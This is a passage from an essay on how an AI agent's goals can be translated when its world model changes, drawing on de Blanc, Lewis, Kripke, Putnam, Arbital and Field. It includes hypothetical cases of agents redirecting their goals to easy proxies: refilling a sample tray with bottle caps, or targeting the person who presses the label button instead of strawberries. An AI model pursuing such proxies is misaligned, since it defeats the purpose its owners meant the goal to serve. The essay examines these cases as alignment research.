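1 1 0 0            0 0 0 0             1 0 0 0   left end
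0 0 1 0            1 0 0 0             0 1 1 0   neither
0 0 0 1            0 1 0 0             0 0 0 1   right end
0 0 0 0            0 0 1 1
```

The second column of T₀ᴿ, for example, has its 1 in the third row, because a step to the right from place 2 leads to place 3. Then the agent discovers that the corridor really has five places:

```
Step left (T₁ᴸ)    Step right (T₁ᴿ)    Observation (A₁)
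1 1 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0           1 0 0 0 0   left end
0 0 1 0 0          1 0 0 0 0           0 1 1 1 0   neither
0 0 0 1 0          0 1 0 0 0           0 0 0 0 1   right end
0 0 0 0 1          0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 1 1
```

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck in several different places, and the best result of ten runs was:

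```
φ (new to old)            φ⁻¹ (old to new)
1  0  0      0  0         1  0.014  0.001  0
0  1  0.503  0  0         0  0.715  0      0
0  0  0.496  1  0         0  0.270  0.283  0
0  0  0      0  1         0  0      0.715  0
                          0  0      0      1
```

Each column of φ shows how a new place maps to the old ones. The two ends map to the old ends, place 2 to old place 2, and place 4 to old place 3. The new middle place is two steps from each end, unlike any place in the old corridor, so φ splits it about evenly between the two old middle places.

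The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc regards this as the intuitive answer. All the utility falls on one state because each model has exactly one state in which the agent sees the right end.

The match is worse in the middle. Suppose the agent is at place 2 of the new corridor and steps right, which always takes it to place 3. The route through the old model goes from new place 2 to old place 2, then to old place 3, and then back to the new corridor. It gives new place 4 a probability of 0.715 and new place 3 only 0.283. This one prediction adds log₂(1/0.283), about 1.8 bits, to the total.

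De Blanc doesn't try a goal in the middle of the corridor, but his matrices show what would happen to one. If the agent wanted to stand at the third of the four places, U = (0, 0, 1, 0) and the new utility is (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent heads for the fourth of the five places. Old place 3 was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits place 4 and the second fits place 3, and the criterion gives place 3 about half as much value as place 4. If the agent had wanted to be at old place 3 because of a chair, which might be at either of these places, the map between the models wouldn't help the agent find it.

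Translating the new goal back into the old model with φ⁻¹ gives (0, 0.134, 0.856, 0). About an eighth of the value has moved to old place 2, which the agent never cared about. A second round trip gives roughly (0, 0.229, 0.752, 0). The agent would still choose old place 3, but each round trip makes the goal slightly less precise.

The loss is more serious in the other direction. Suppose an agent with the five-place model wants to stand in the middle, so its utility is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Translating this into the four-place model and back gives (0, 0.270, 0.276, 0.283, 0). The agent now slightly prefers the fourth place, so translating a goal through other models can change where the agent ends up. De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to an identity matrix, which changes nothing. This is reasonable for φφ⁻¹, the trip from the old model and back, although one entry in his printed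 version, 0.137 in the first row, should be 0.001 according to his own matrices. But φ⁻¹φ is not that close, since it maps the middle place back to itself with a weight of only 0.276.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models, and for large ones it takes too much computation to be practical.

### Two objections to the map

A reader who replied to the paper liked its premise but raised two objections. The smaller one is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ, because the evidence for a new model nearly always comes with a mapping. Special relativity, for example, restricted velocities to the range from −c to c, where c is the speed of light, and came with a rule for adding velocities within that range. Physicists never had to guess which quantities in the old and new theories corresponded.

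This is a good point about scientists, who build each theory with the last one in view. It is weaker for an agent that is given a finished model, as when someone upgrades the robot, or for one that learns a model nobody can read. But when the evidence includes a mapping between the old and new models, an algorithm that looks only at structure discards useful information.

A bigger objection is that U∘φ may be well defined and still not be what the agent wants. Suppose a robot's world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The robot then discovers that the line really has a hundred positions, 0 to 99. If φ maps each new position to an old one by dividing by ten and rounding down, positions 90 to 99 all have a utility of 9, so a robot that wanted to reach the end of the line has no reason to go past 90. The natural translation would give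 position x a utility of x/10, which keeps rising.

The reader proposes starting with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and choosing the most probable one whose average over each group of ten equals the old value. (Strictly, this condition rules out x/10, whose averages are 0.45 too high, but allows x/10 − 0.45, which ranks the positions identically.) The designer has to supply the initial distribution, which would favour smooth, symmetrical and simple functions. The same problem comes up with risk. A robot may have been cautious about gambling with one resource, but nothing makes it cautious about a second resource it discovers later unless its designer has thought about it.

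Another reader answered that de Blanc's φ yields probabilities, so it can change gradually and need not produce steps. This happens in the corridor, where utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four old places become 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4 for the five new ones. But nothing guarantees a smooth result, because the matching criterion compares the two models without using U. The old role can't determine the value of distinctions that the old model didn't make.

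### When two things fill the role equally well

This example is invented, not taken from de Blanc. An agent's old model has two states, a hall and a room with a clear liquid in it, and one action, *go*, which moves the agent between them. The agent wants to be where the water is, so the room has a utility of 1 and the hall 0. Then it learns that there are two rooms, and that *go* takes it from the hall to either one with equal probability. One room holds water and the other holds a lookalike, as on Putnam's Twin Earth. The agent can't tell the rooms apart with its sensors.

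The best φ maps the hall to the hall and both new rooms to the old room, while φ⁻¹ maps the old room to each new one with probability one half. Every term in de Blanc's total is then zero, so the translation is perfect by his criterion. The new utilities are 0 for the hall and 1 for each room, so the agent values the lookalike as much as the water.

A better algorithm of the same kind wouldn't help, because swapping the two rooms' labels would leave the new model the same, and de Blanc requires that labels make no difference. A chemical test would distinguish the rooms, but the old model contains no such test, so the agent would still have to decide which result meant water.

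The best reply is to include more in the role. Lewis thought that a word's causal history can be part of the description people associate with it, a view known as causal descriptivism. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers gives the example of the name "Gödel", which on this view means something like "the entity causally responsible for my use of 'Gödel'". The agent's concept of water could likewise include "the liquid I was drinking when I acquired this goal". If the agent has a record of which room that was, the rooms no longer have the same role.

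This solves the problem, but only by making the anchor part of the role, and it works only if the agent has kept the record. It is also unnecessary for some goals. If the agent only wanted to quench its thirst, and both liquids do that, it should value the rooms equally.

### Newman's objection

In the two-room example, one extra thing fills the role. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell held that science tells us only about the structure of the unobservable world, and Newman replied that almost any collection with enough objects has the required structure.

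For example, suppose a theory claims only that some relation arranges four things in a line, and the four things are a teaspoon, a dog, a hat and the moon. In logic, a relation can be any set of ordered pairs, so the pairs (teaspoon, dog), (dog, hat) and (hat, moon) form a relation that arranges them in a line. The theory is therefore true of any four objects. A purely structural goal would be just as easy to satisfy. If the agent's goal were "be at the last place in the line", being at the moon would satisfy it.

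Raatikainen (2020), in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, applies the objection to philosophers who use Lewis's method to analyse concepts of every kind. He distinguishes Newman's original argument, in which every term becomes a variable, from a newer version in which only the theoretical terms do. The newer version is relevant here because Lewis keeps his O-terms fixed. If a theory is right about everything observable, its Ramsey sentence is almost bound to be true, even if its claims about unobservable things are badly wrong, because some arbitrary sets of objects can take the place of those things.

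Lewis required that exactly one set of things realise the theory, but Raatikainen argues that this doesn't help. If there are enough unobserved objects, they can be swapped freely, so the theory doesn't have exactly one realisation. Keeping the requirement therefore makes the goal impossible to satisfy, while dropping it lets nearly anything satisfy the goal.

This problem most affects goals about latent variables, such as other people's happiness. Wentworth thinks people mostly have goals of this kind. Suppose an engineer defines happiness for an AI as whatever hidden quantity has certain relations to smiles, tears and what people report. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, countless quantities fit the definition, and most of them have nothing to do with how anyone feels.

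Lewis later proposed that words refer only to relatively *natural* properties, meaning those close to the fundamental properties of physics, and not to arbitrary collections. Raatikainen is sceptical because *natural* is itself a theoretical term, so the method would eventually replace it with a variable too. He also rejects the idea that the terms are just ambiguous, because they would then have huge numbers of unrelated referents.

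Chalmers accepts that naturalness matters, but thinks it usually matters because speakers already have it in mind. For example, people who learn about fool's gold judge for themselves that "gold" means the element and doesn't include its imitation. In his view, Newman's argument refutes the claim that *every* word gets its referent from a description, but not the more modest view that most words do and a few basic ones are connected to the world in some other way.

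The best reply on behalf of role-preserving translation is that words like "causes" should keep their ordinary meaning, and Lewis's 1970 paper already contains much of this reply. He was answering John Winnie, who had proved that no scientific theory has a unique realisation. Winnie's proof lets words like "bigger than" change their meaning when they apply to unobservable things. Lewis saw no reason to allow this, and the same goes for "causes". If "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning, happiness has to be something that actually causes smiles, not an arbitrary set of pairs.

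De Blanc's algorithm is similarly protected. It can't invent relations between the new states, because it has to use the new model's own transition probabilities, which the agent relies on to predict the effects of its actions. *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) goes further and defends the view that the structure of the world is modal, meaning that it concerns what can and must happen, and that observable things are what they are because of their place in that structure. If so, one can't separate observable things from unobservable ones and replace only the unobservable ones with variables, so the standard objection doesn't arise. The paper allows that related problems may remain.

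### When nothing fills the role

A role can also be too demanding. Yudkowsky's diamond machine, which ignored the world it could see, has a more detailed version called AIXI-atomic. It is a variant of Hutter's AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes made of classical atoms. Its utility function counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and carbon atoms are basic objects in every universe it can consider.

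The real universe contains nuclei, electrons and quantum fields, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest one that fits the data may be that the agent's webcam is connected to an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. Its behavior is hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in the real universe.

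The agent's goal could have caused the same behaviour by itself, although its beliefs seem to be at fault. An agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks acts exactly like one that believes in them but assigns the same utility to everything that could happen there. In both cases the agent cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms. Its concept of diamond has a strict role that includes being made of basic objects, and nothing in our universe fills that role.

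*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a similar risk for agents that learn a model of their environment and then search it for the variable that matches a description in their utility function. For example, if an agent's utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, it must recognise both John Smith and his health. The paper warns that the description may match nothing in the learned model. Whoever writes the description therefore assumes something about what the world contains, and the agent can't work properly if that assumption is false.

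The best reply is Lewis's allowance that a role can be filled "or near enough". Most of what the old model contained about carbon is still true, including that carbon atoms bond to four neighbours and that diamond is hard and clear. The claim that carbon atoms have no parts is false, but the detective's claim about 11:17 was also false, and that was no reason to let the murderers go. If the role doesn't include being fundamental, a pattern of smaller particles can fill it, and the diamond in our universe counts. An agent built like AIXI-atomic would also need a richer prior.

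How much of the role to leave out is a matter of judgement. Lewis notes that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations and more likely to have none, and the same goes for the role in a goal. If an owner removes only "fundamental" from the role of carbon, her goal picks out diamonds again. If she also removed the atoms' weight and required only that each atom is bonded to four others of the same kind, silicon crystals would fill the role too.

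## Translating a goal by keeping its referent

An owner who worries about silicon crystals could stop trying to describe diamond. She could keep a few real diamonds in a drawer and let her goal cover whatever they turn out to be. This is roughly how Putnam thought the word "water" works, and the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of words like "gold" and "tiger". As a method for translating goals, their account has three steps:

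1. Keep the samples, or a record of the causal contacts, from which the agent acquired the concept.
2. Find those samples in the new model and see what they are.
3. Give the goal's value to everything of the same kind.

Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, divides Kripke's account into two parts. First, in a baptism, someone singles out a thing by pointing or with a description and names it. Then other people pick up the word from the first speakers and pass it on. These later speakers may know almost nothing about the thing, but they refer to it as long as they mean to use the word for whatever the earlier speakers used it for. So an agent doesn't need samples of its own. If the spare-change robot passes its goal to a second robot that has never seen a coin, the coins in the first robot's tray still determine what the second robot's goal refers to.

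In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam allows for samples that include mistakes. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" assumes that it holds the same liquid as most of what people around her call water. If it holds gin, she doesn't want anyone to accept her definition, and some fallback applies instead. Only the *normal* members of the sample set the standard. This deals with the three tokens among the 200 objects in the robot's tray, but it wouldn't help an owner whose robot had collected mostly tokens.

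Putnam also argues that "water", applied to any possible situation, covers whatever is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world, not whatever is the same liquid as the sample in that situation. Kripke calls words that work this way *rigid*.

The difference matters for a goal because an agent chooses between possible futures. Suppose the robot's goal is to collect things of the same kind as the objects in its tray, and it can empty the tray and fill it with bottle caps. If the sample is whatever the tray holds in each future, the robot can make bottle caps count as "coins" and then collect thousands of them. If the sample is what the tray held when the robot acquired its goal, refilling the tray gains it nothing. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, similarly requires an agent to treat the boundaries of what it values as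 a historical fact that its future choices can't affect.

### Rebinding diamond

The main example on Arbital is Yudkowsky's diamond machine. In one version, carbon atoms are basic objects with the type number 6, and the utility function counts those bonded to exactly four others.

Suppose this machine, unlike AIXI-atomic, can come to believe in nuclear physics. Its new model has no type-6 objects. Common sense suggests that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and a bond is a sharing of electrons, so the machine should now count each nucleus that has six protons and shares electrons with four others like it. Arbital calls this change *utility rebinding* and describes finding a formula for it, even for a machine with unlimited computing power, as an open problem.

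With the three steps, we at least know where to look. The samples are the diamonds that the programmers had when they wrote the goal. In the new model, these are lattices of six-proton nuclei, so the goal now covers every lattice of that kind (leaving aside whether heavier isotopes of carbon count). A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams and has about 10²² carbon atoms, nearly all bonded to four others, so the old and new counts should both be about 10²².

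An actual machine would probably need rebinding long before it discovered any new physics. It wouldn't model most things atom by atom. It might represent an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and in terms of atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, such a machine would likely find more efficient ways to represent diamond well before it learned anything new about what diamond is. Its programmers could then be unable to find diamond in the model, even if they knew exactly what diamond is.

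### Searching by description and by cause

The second step requires finding the samples in the new model. Arbital discusses two ways to do this, and both need a model that programmers can search, such as one written in a causal language.

One way is to search the model for things that consist of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs, and that share Xs with four similar things in a tetrahedral structure. In today's physics the Xs are electrons and the others are protons and neutrons, but the search doesn't depend on those names, so the programmers can repeat it whenever the model changes. Like Lewis's method, this keeps the concept's role, or at least the structural part. Programmers who knew nothing about protons could only have searched for "things bound to four similar things", which would also match silicon.

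The other way starts from the evidence and looks for "the causes of pictures of diamonds". Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* explains the idea with strawberries. When a teacher shows an AI a strawberry, the teacher means that a nearby cause of the pixels the AI receives is a strawberry. If the AI took the pixels to be the target, it would have a percept goal. Searching by cause keeps the referent, because the same stones caused the pictures whether or not the world model includes protons.

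A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the whole problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which nobody would try with a serious goal. An agent that learned a concept from its perceptions could use the same method to learn it again under the new physics, and its beliefs about what the concept refers to would probably adjust by themselves. This is a good argument against hand-written definitions, but learning the concept again helps only if the agent arrives at the right kind and the right cause, and it could get either wrong.

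### One sample, many kinds

Philosophers call the first difficulty the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's classic statement of it. An echidna is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. If someone introduces a word by pointing at an echidna, what makes it a word for echidnas and not for mammals?

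The diamonds in the owner's drawer are also crystals, gemstones and pieces of carbon. If "the same kind" means the same chemical element, graphite counts too, though each of its atoms is bonded to only three others. A machine with that goal could fill the universe with graphite.

The usual answer is that pointing needs a category word to go with it, such as "this *species*" or "this *crystal*". Sankey accepts this in *Translation Failure Between Theories* and argues that two expressions are translations of each other only if something determines their reference in the same way. A translation therefore has to keep the category as well as the things the word covers. If the programmers had pointed at a diamond's atoms and said "this kind of indivisible object", nuclear physics would have no translation for their term, because it doesn't include that category. It could still have another term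 for the same atoms, and Sankey thinks that shared reference is enough for comparing two theories. It is also enough to keep a goal aimed at the same stones, so "translation" has a looser sense here than in his paper.

People can also be wrong about the category a thing belongs to. Kripke imagines that cats turn out to be demons planted by a magician. He would say that cats still exist but aren't animals. But if people had introduced "cat" as a word for "that animal species", they would have to say that there are no cats. Someone whose goal is to feed the local cats would keep buying cat food in the first case and stop in the second.

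Reinikainen thinks that samples alone can sometimes determine which kind a word refers to. He draws on Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau, who point out that some properties of a thing explain most of its other properties. A cat's genes and ancestry explain why it has whiskers, why it hunts and why it is a mammal. Being a mammal doesn't explain all of these features, and having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat. So a word introduced with cats as samples refers to cats, because being a cat accounts for the features that led the speaker to introduce the word.

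He also gives a reason for wanting this kind of answer. If naming cats requires a true description like "animal species", then people must already have had words for that description. Those words would have needed descriptions of their own, and it is hard to see where the series could start. He adds that children learn "dog" before "animal".

This works well for diamond. The arrangement of the carbon atoms explains why the stones are hard and clear, whereas being carbon doesn't, since graphite is also carbon but is soft and black. Reinikainen claims it only for observable natural kinds, and coins show why. The best explanation of a coin's size, metal and markings is that a mint struck it. Using that explanation to pick out coins would exclude arcade tokens and forgeries in the right alloy, but it would include foreign coins that the owner can't spend. Putnam thought that our interests help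 determine what counts as the same liquid, and here the owner's interest in spending the coins seems to have to determine which ones count.

### The wrong cause

The other difficulty is that every observation has a long chain of causes. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI is supposed to learn what a strawberry is from these labels. But the causes of each label include a strawberry farm, the strawberry, the person who put it on the pedestal, and the second person's eyes, judgement and finger. An agent that looks for "the cause" of a label could settle on things that come from strawberry farms, or on whatever gets the button pressed.

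The later causes also fit the labels better. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. A theory about what presses the button can explain this label, but a theory about strawberries can't. Nor can a theory about strawberries explain the labels she gives to plastic strawberries that fool her. The better the agent understands the situation, the more its best explanation will be about the button. Experiments make this worse, because an agent that tests its theory by making a plastic strawberry or pressing the button itself gets a positive label.

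An agent whose first model includes strawberries but no psychology can explain the labels only in terms of strawberries. If its next model also includes the person at the button, her beliefs explain the same labels better. Learning the concept again, as the commenter suggests, would then move the goal from strawberries to her beliefs, although nothing about strawberries has changed.

Arbital considers several remedies, none of them complete:

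- The agent could stay very close to the positive examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.
- It could ask people which concept they meant. It would have to ask in words, since any real experiment favours the button.
- Its designers could rule out explanations that pass through the person or the button. A very capable agent might then find some complicated property of the object that amounts to a model of how she reacts to it.

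Asking people also raises the original problem, because the agent has to find its programmers in the new model. If it thinks of them as made of fundamental carbon atoms, it may not find any.

Arbital also credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with a stranger possibility. A very advanced AI might reason that distant superintelligences are simulating many AIs exactly like it. The most probable cause of its sense data would then be whatever those superintelligences chose, and its goal would refer to that.

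The three steps avoid some of this if the agent records the objects rather than the labels. An owner who keeps the strawberries, or at least notes which physical things they were, can ask what those things are in the new model, whatever turns out to best explain the button. She has to decide to do this in advance, while she still knows which part of the chain she was pointing at.

### Adding a description to the cause

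Kripke and Putnam suggested that scientists can name something unobservable through its effects, so that the word refers to whatever causes them. Critics replied that this makes it too easy for a word to refer to something. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for the supposed cause of combustion, and since oxygen is involved in combustion, the word would refer to oxygen. An agent that translated its goal of collecting phlogiston this way would collect oxygen.

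Raatikainen thinks the critics distort Kripke's theory. In that theory, the causal chain runs from earlier to later users of a word, and the thing itself doesn't have to cause anyone to use it. Kripke also meant the theory mainly for ordinary names and observable kinds. "Phlogiston" is more like "Jack the Ripper", which Kripke was willing to treat as meaning whoever committed all or most of a certain series of murders. If a different person committed each murder, there was no Jack the Ripper. This suggests a sensible limit on translating goals by referent. An agent that learned a concept only from a description has no samples to find in the new model, so its owner has to go back to the concept's role.

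Other philosophers combine causes and descriptions in a single theory, as Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher did for natural kinds in 2000. On their account, speakers have some samples, a list of the samples' properties, and a guess that one underlying structure helps to cause every property on the list. For example, water looks clear partly because of the light, and quenches thirst partly because of the drinker's body. The cause these properties share is the liquid's structure, so "water" refers to whatever has that structure. In a passage that Reinikainen quotes, Stanford and Kitcher admit that the guess "could be wrong".

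A robot's camera is part of the cause of everything the robot sees, so a rule that looked only for a common cause would select the camera. Their account excludes it by requiring the structure to be *inside* the samples.

Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, starts from a formula that Stathis Psillos proposed for words for unobservable things:

t refers to x if and only if x causes the effects E, and D(x)

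Here t is the term and D describes how x is supposed to bring about the effects. Oxygen doesn't fit D for "phlogiston", because chemists thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, whereas they actually take up oxygen from the air. It is hard to decide how much to include in D, which needs enough detail to exclude oxygen but not so much that nothing will fit it after the next change of theory. Psillos relies on scientists to include about the right amount.

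Hao doubts that they always do. Early physicists thought that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics denies, so a D that included this belief would fit nothing. Her solution is to include the conditions under which scientists observed the property. D then has two parts:

- **The causal properties** by which scientists detect the thing.
- **The experimental set-up**, as practical instructions for building the apparatus and running it, including conditions like temperature and pressure.

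The uncertainty principle limits how precisely an electron's position and momentum can both be definite, but a cloud chamber, which shows particle tracks, measures too coarsely for this limit to matter. Inside the chamber, electrons do appear to have both. A chamber built today from the old instructions will still detect electrons, so Hao's description stays exactly true when the theory changes. Hao therefore doesn't need Lewis's allowance that a thing can fit a description "near enough". No set-up makes the description of phlogiston true, because nothing does what chemists thought phlogiston did.

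She also argues that a person needs the causal description to have the thing in mind at all. In an example she adapts from Berent Enç, Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it Snowwhite. The next morning, his teacup is broken. Unless he has noticed something like tooth marks or footprints, he has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it. If his goal were to catch Snowwhite, he wouldn't know what to look for.

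Under Hao's proposal, an agent could keep a record of how it found its samples, including the camera, the lighting and the rooms. Someone could then use the new model to work out what that procedure was detecting, even if the agent now has different sensors. But Hao requires that only members of the kind show the properties under the recorded conditions, and the robot's camera fails this test in a house with arcade tokens, because the tokens show them too.

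On Iikawa and Sasaki's view in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, relevant future theorists help to settle what a term refers to now. Something like this happens whenever an agent translates its own goal, since the later agent does the translating. If the later agent can choose the referent, it might choose one that is easy to obtain, such as bottle caps.

### Punishing witches

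All these refinements help the method to find the right referent. They don't establish that the agent should still want it.

Suppose a magistrate's goal is to punish witches. His concept has a good anchor, because he has met many women whose neighbours accused them of witchcraft. Then he stops believing in magic. If he follows the three steps, he re-examines his samples and finds that they are ordinary women who were accused. His goal now covers those women and others like them, so he keeps punishing them even though he has learned that they are innocent.

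Keeping the goal's conceptual role gives the answer nearly everyone would accept. Witches were supposed to harm their neighbours by magic, and since nobody does that, there is nobody to punish.

Philosophers find the word "witch" awkward for the same reason. Reinikainen mentions it alongside "phlogiston" as a word that arguably refers to nothing, although the people who introduced it were in contact with something real. This looks inconsistent with Kripke's demon example. If cats could turn out to be demons and still be cats, it is unclear why witches couldn't turn out to be ordinary women and still be witches.

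People do sometimes talk that way. A historian can write that the witches of Salem were innocent and that there have never been witches, and readers will understand both sentences. *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) reports experiments supporting the view that words for natural kinds have a causal reading in some conversations and a descriptive reading in others. If "witch" is similar, then its meaning can't determine what the magistrate should do.

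The reason behind each goal distinguishes the witch hunter from someone who feeds the local cats. The witch hunter wanted to punish witches because of the harm he believed they did, but none of the women in his sample had done that harm. The other person feeds the cats because they are hungry, and that reason would still hold if the cats turned out to be demons, assuming demons get hungry.

A defender of keeping the referent could reply that a mixed account solves the problem. If D includes "harms people by magic", then "witch" refers to no one, and the magistrate has no one to punish. This is correct, but the result depends entirely on the description, which has to be the right one. Witch-finders also relied on physical signs, such as a spot on the skin that didn't bleed when pricked. Some people do have such spots, so a D that mentioned only the spot would give the word a referent and the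 magistrate someone to punish. Hao's account is for unobservable things in science, where a description only has to identify the right thing. The description in a goal also has to include whatever made the thing worth pursuing or punishing.

Keeping the referent is therefore not a safe general rule. It suits goals about a grandfather's coin or a missing friend, where the agent cares about the thing itself, whatever it turns out to be. It goes wrong when the agent cared about the thing only because of a belief that the new model has removed. In a milder case, someone who keeps taking the cinnabar pills because he always meant cinnabar by "the medicine" keeps his referent but poisons himself. Looking more closely at the samples wouldn't correct either mistake, because the magistrate's prisoners really are the women he meant and the pills really are cinnabar.

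## When the referent turns out to be several things

The women in the magistrate's sample were all the same kind of thing. But sometimes a new model contains two things that the old concept could equally well have referred to, and studying the samples won't decide between them. The best-known example is Newton's word "mass".

### Two candidates for "mass"

Newton believed that a body has the same mass at every speed, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. No quantity in relativity fits both beliefs. Rest mass, m, is the same at every speed, but multiplying it by the velocity gives too little momentum. Relativistic mass, M, gives the right momentum but grows as the body speeds up. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, quotes the formula from a letter of Einstein's:

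M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing settles whether Newton meant rest mass or relativistic mass. Ryan (2002) sets out the reasoning in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*. Newton's two beliefs can't both be true whichever quantity he meant, so they give no reason to prefer one. Many of his other statements are true either way. Field's examples include a report that an object on a pan balance has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, and the law that a more massive body needs more force to accelerate between two given speeds. If "mass" had referred to nothing, these statements wouldn't be true. Field concludes that the word *partially denoted* each quantity and fully denoted neither.

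This is different from ambiguity. A modern physicist who uses "mass" for both quantities means one or the other each time, and can say which. On Field's view, every time Newton used the word, it referred partly to one quantity and partly to the other. Newton couldn't have said which one he meant if asked, because he had no way to tell them apart.

Under the accompanying truth rule, a sentence is true if it is true on both candidates for the word's referent, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The word must refer to the same candidate throughout the sentence. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass (M) and false of rest mass (m), so it is neither true nor false. "Mass is the same at every speed" is also neither, because it is true of m and false of M. Joining the two with "and" makes a sentence that is false on both candidates, and therefore false, although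 neither half is false on its own.

Field's claim is local. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) contrasts it with W. V. Quine's much broader view that there is never a fact about whether a stranger's word for rabbits refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied that Newton referred to rest mass all along. Later decisions about how to use the word "mass" can't settle what Newton's use of it picked out, even when they favor rest mass. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass has been going out of use, and that its critics simply call rest mass "mass". In the letter Petkov quotes, Einstein already thought it improper to speak of the mass M of a moving body, though Petkov also complains that an English translation of the letter contains phrases the German lacks. Such decisions matter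 more for a goal written last week, since its author may well have meant what her textbook means.

Ryan prefers an objection by the philosopher David Papineau. Field thinks that many current scientific terms are probably indeterminate too. If "rest mass" is one of them, Field can't use it to show that Newton's report about the pan balance was determinately true. This seems too strong, because the report left a margin of ten grams and stays true as long as every quantity that "rest mass" might turn out to cover falls within that margin. The objection still shows that no translation is final.

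Field accepts this in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people used "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight. A 10 kg rock on the Moon weighs about 16 newtons, and a 5 kg rock on Earth weighs about 49. In the old sense of the phrase, there is no fact about which is heavier. Newton separated mass from weight, Einstein's theory then split mass, and future physicists may find distinctions that we miss.

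### How crowded the candidates are

Thomas Kuhn went further than Field and held that Einstein's word "mass" refers to something different from Newton's, so Newton's mass isn't even among the candidates. Not everyone agrees that relativity disturbed the word's reference at all. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, thinks the answer depends on how closely the possible referents are packed. Mathematical functions are packed so densely that any slight change in a description picks out a different one. For example, y = x and y = sin x are almost the same near zero. Other things are sparse. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, it contains ten coins, because it can't contain 10.2.

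If the possible referents of "mass" are sparse, small errors in Newton's theory don't change what the word refers to. Both theories give the Moon the same mass, up to differences that nobody could easily measure, and there is no other possible referent nearby. If the possible referents are dense, even those differences are enough to change the referent. Norton adds that realists about science will tend to see sparse spaces and antirealists dense ones, so he doesn't expect them to agree.

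He is right about the Moon, whose relativistic mass at its orbital speed exceeds its rest mass by about six parts in a trillion. But he compares the theories only at low speeds, where both apply, and a goal has to cover whatever the agent can bring about. His rough description of mass as a body's resistance to acceleration doesn't pick out one quantity at high speeds. Petkov notes that Einstein defined two relativistic masses in 1905, longitudinal and transverse. By the modern formulas, a 0.9 kg body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light resists a change of direction as much as a slow 1.125 kg body would, and resists speeding up as much as a slow body of about 1.76 kg. So "mass" has only a few candidate referents rather than a continuum. An agent's owner can list them in the new model without settling the argument about realism.

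### A limit of one kilogram

Suppose an agent that believes Newton's physics has the goal "keep the mass in the chamber at or below 1 kg", and then learns relativity. A body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 times its rest mass.

| What is in the chamber | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Limit of 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.9 kg body at rest | 0.9 kg | 0.9 kg | Kept on both |
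| The same body at 0.6 of light speed | 0.9 kg | 1.125 kg | Kept on one, broken on the other |
| A 1.1 kg body at rest | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg | Broken on both |

By Field's rule, "the limit is kept" is true in the top row, false in the bottom row and neither in the middle one. The 0.9 kg body reaches a relativistic mass of 1 kg at about 0.44 of light speed, so an agent that can't make it move that fast never has to choose between its rest mass and its relativistic mass.

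The concept of carbon splits in a different way. The diamond machine's old model had one kind of carbon atom. Once the machine learns about neutrons, it finds carbon-12 and carbon-14, which form the same bonds, though carbon-14 has two more neutrons. Carbon-14 is rare in nature, but a machine that can bombard nitrogen with neutrons could make more, so it matters whether diamond made from carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, and half of it turns back into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The old model had no atoms that decay, so the old goal doesn't settle whether a diamond that slowly turns into nitrogen is worth making.

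The candidates can also be much less alike. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and counted both fires and chili peppers as sources of it. Then they learn that a fire's heat is the disordered motion of molecules, whereas a chili pepper contains a chemical that acts on some of the same nerve endings. They might go on valuing both. Or they might decide that they had only ever cared about fires and had put the peppers in the same category by mistake. Rest mass and relativistic mass at least both come in kilograms, but there is no obvious number of peppers that equals a fire. (Persons might split as well, if one person could divide into two.)

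### What an agent could do about it

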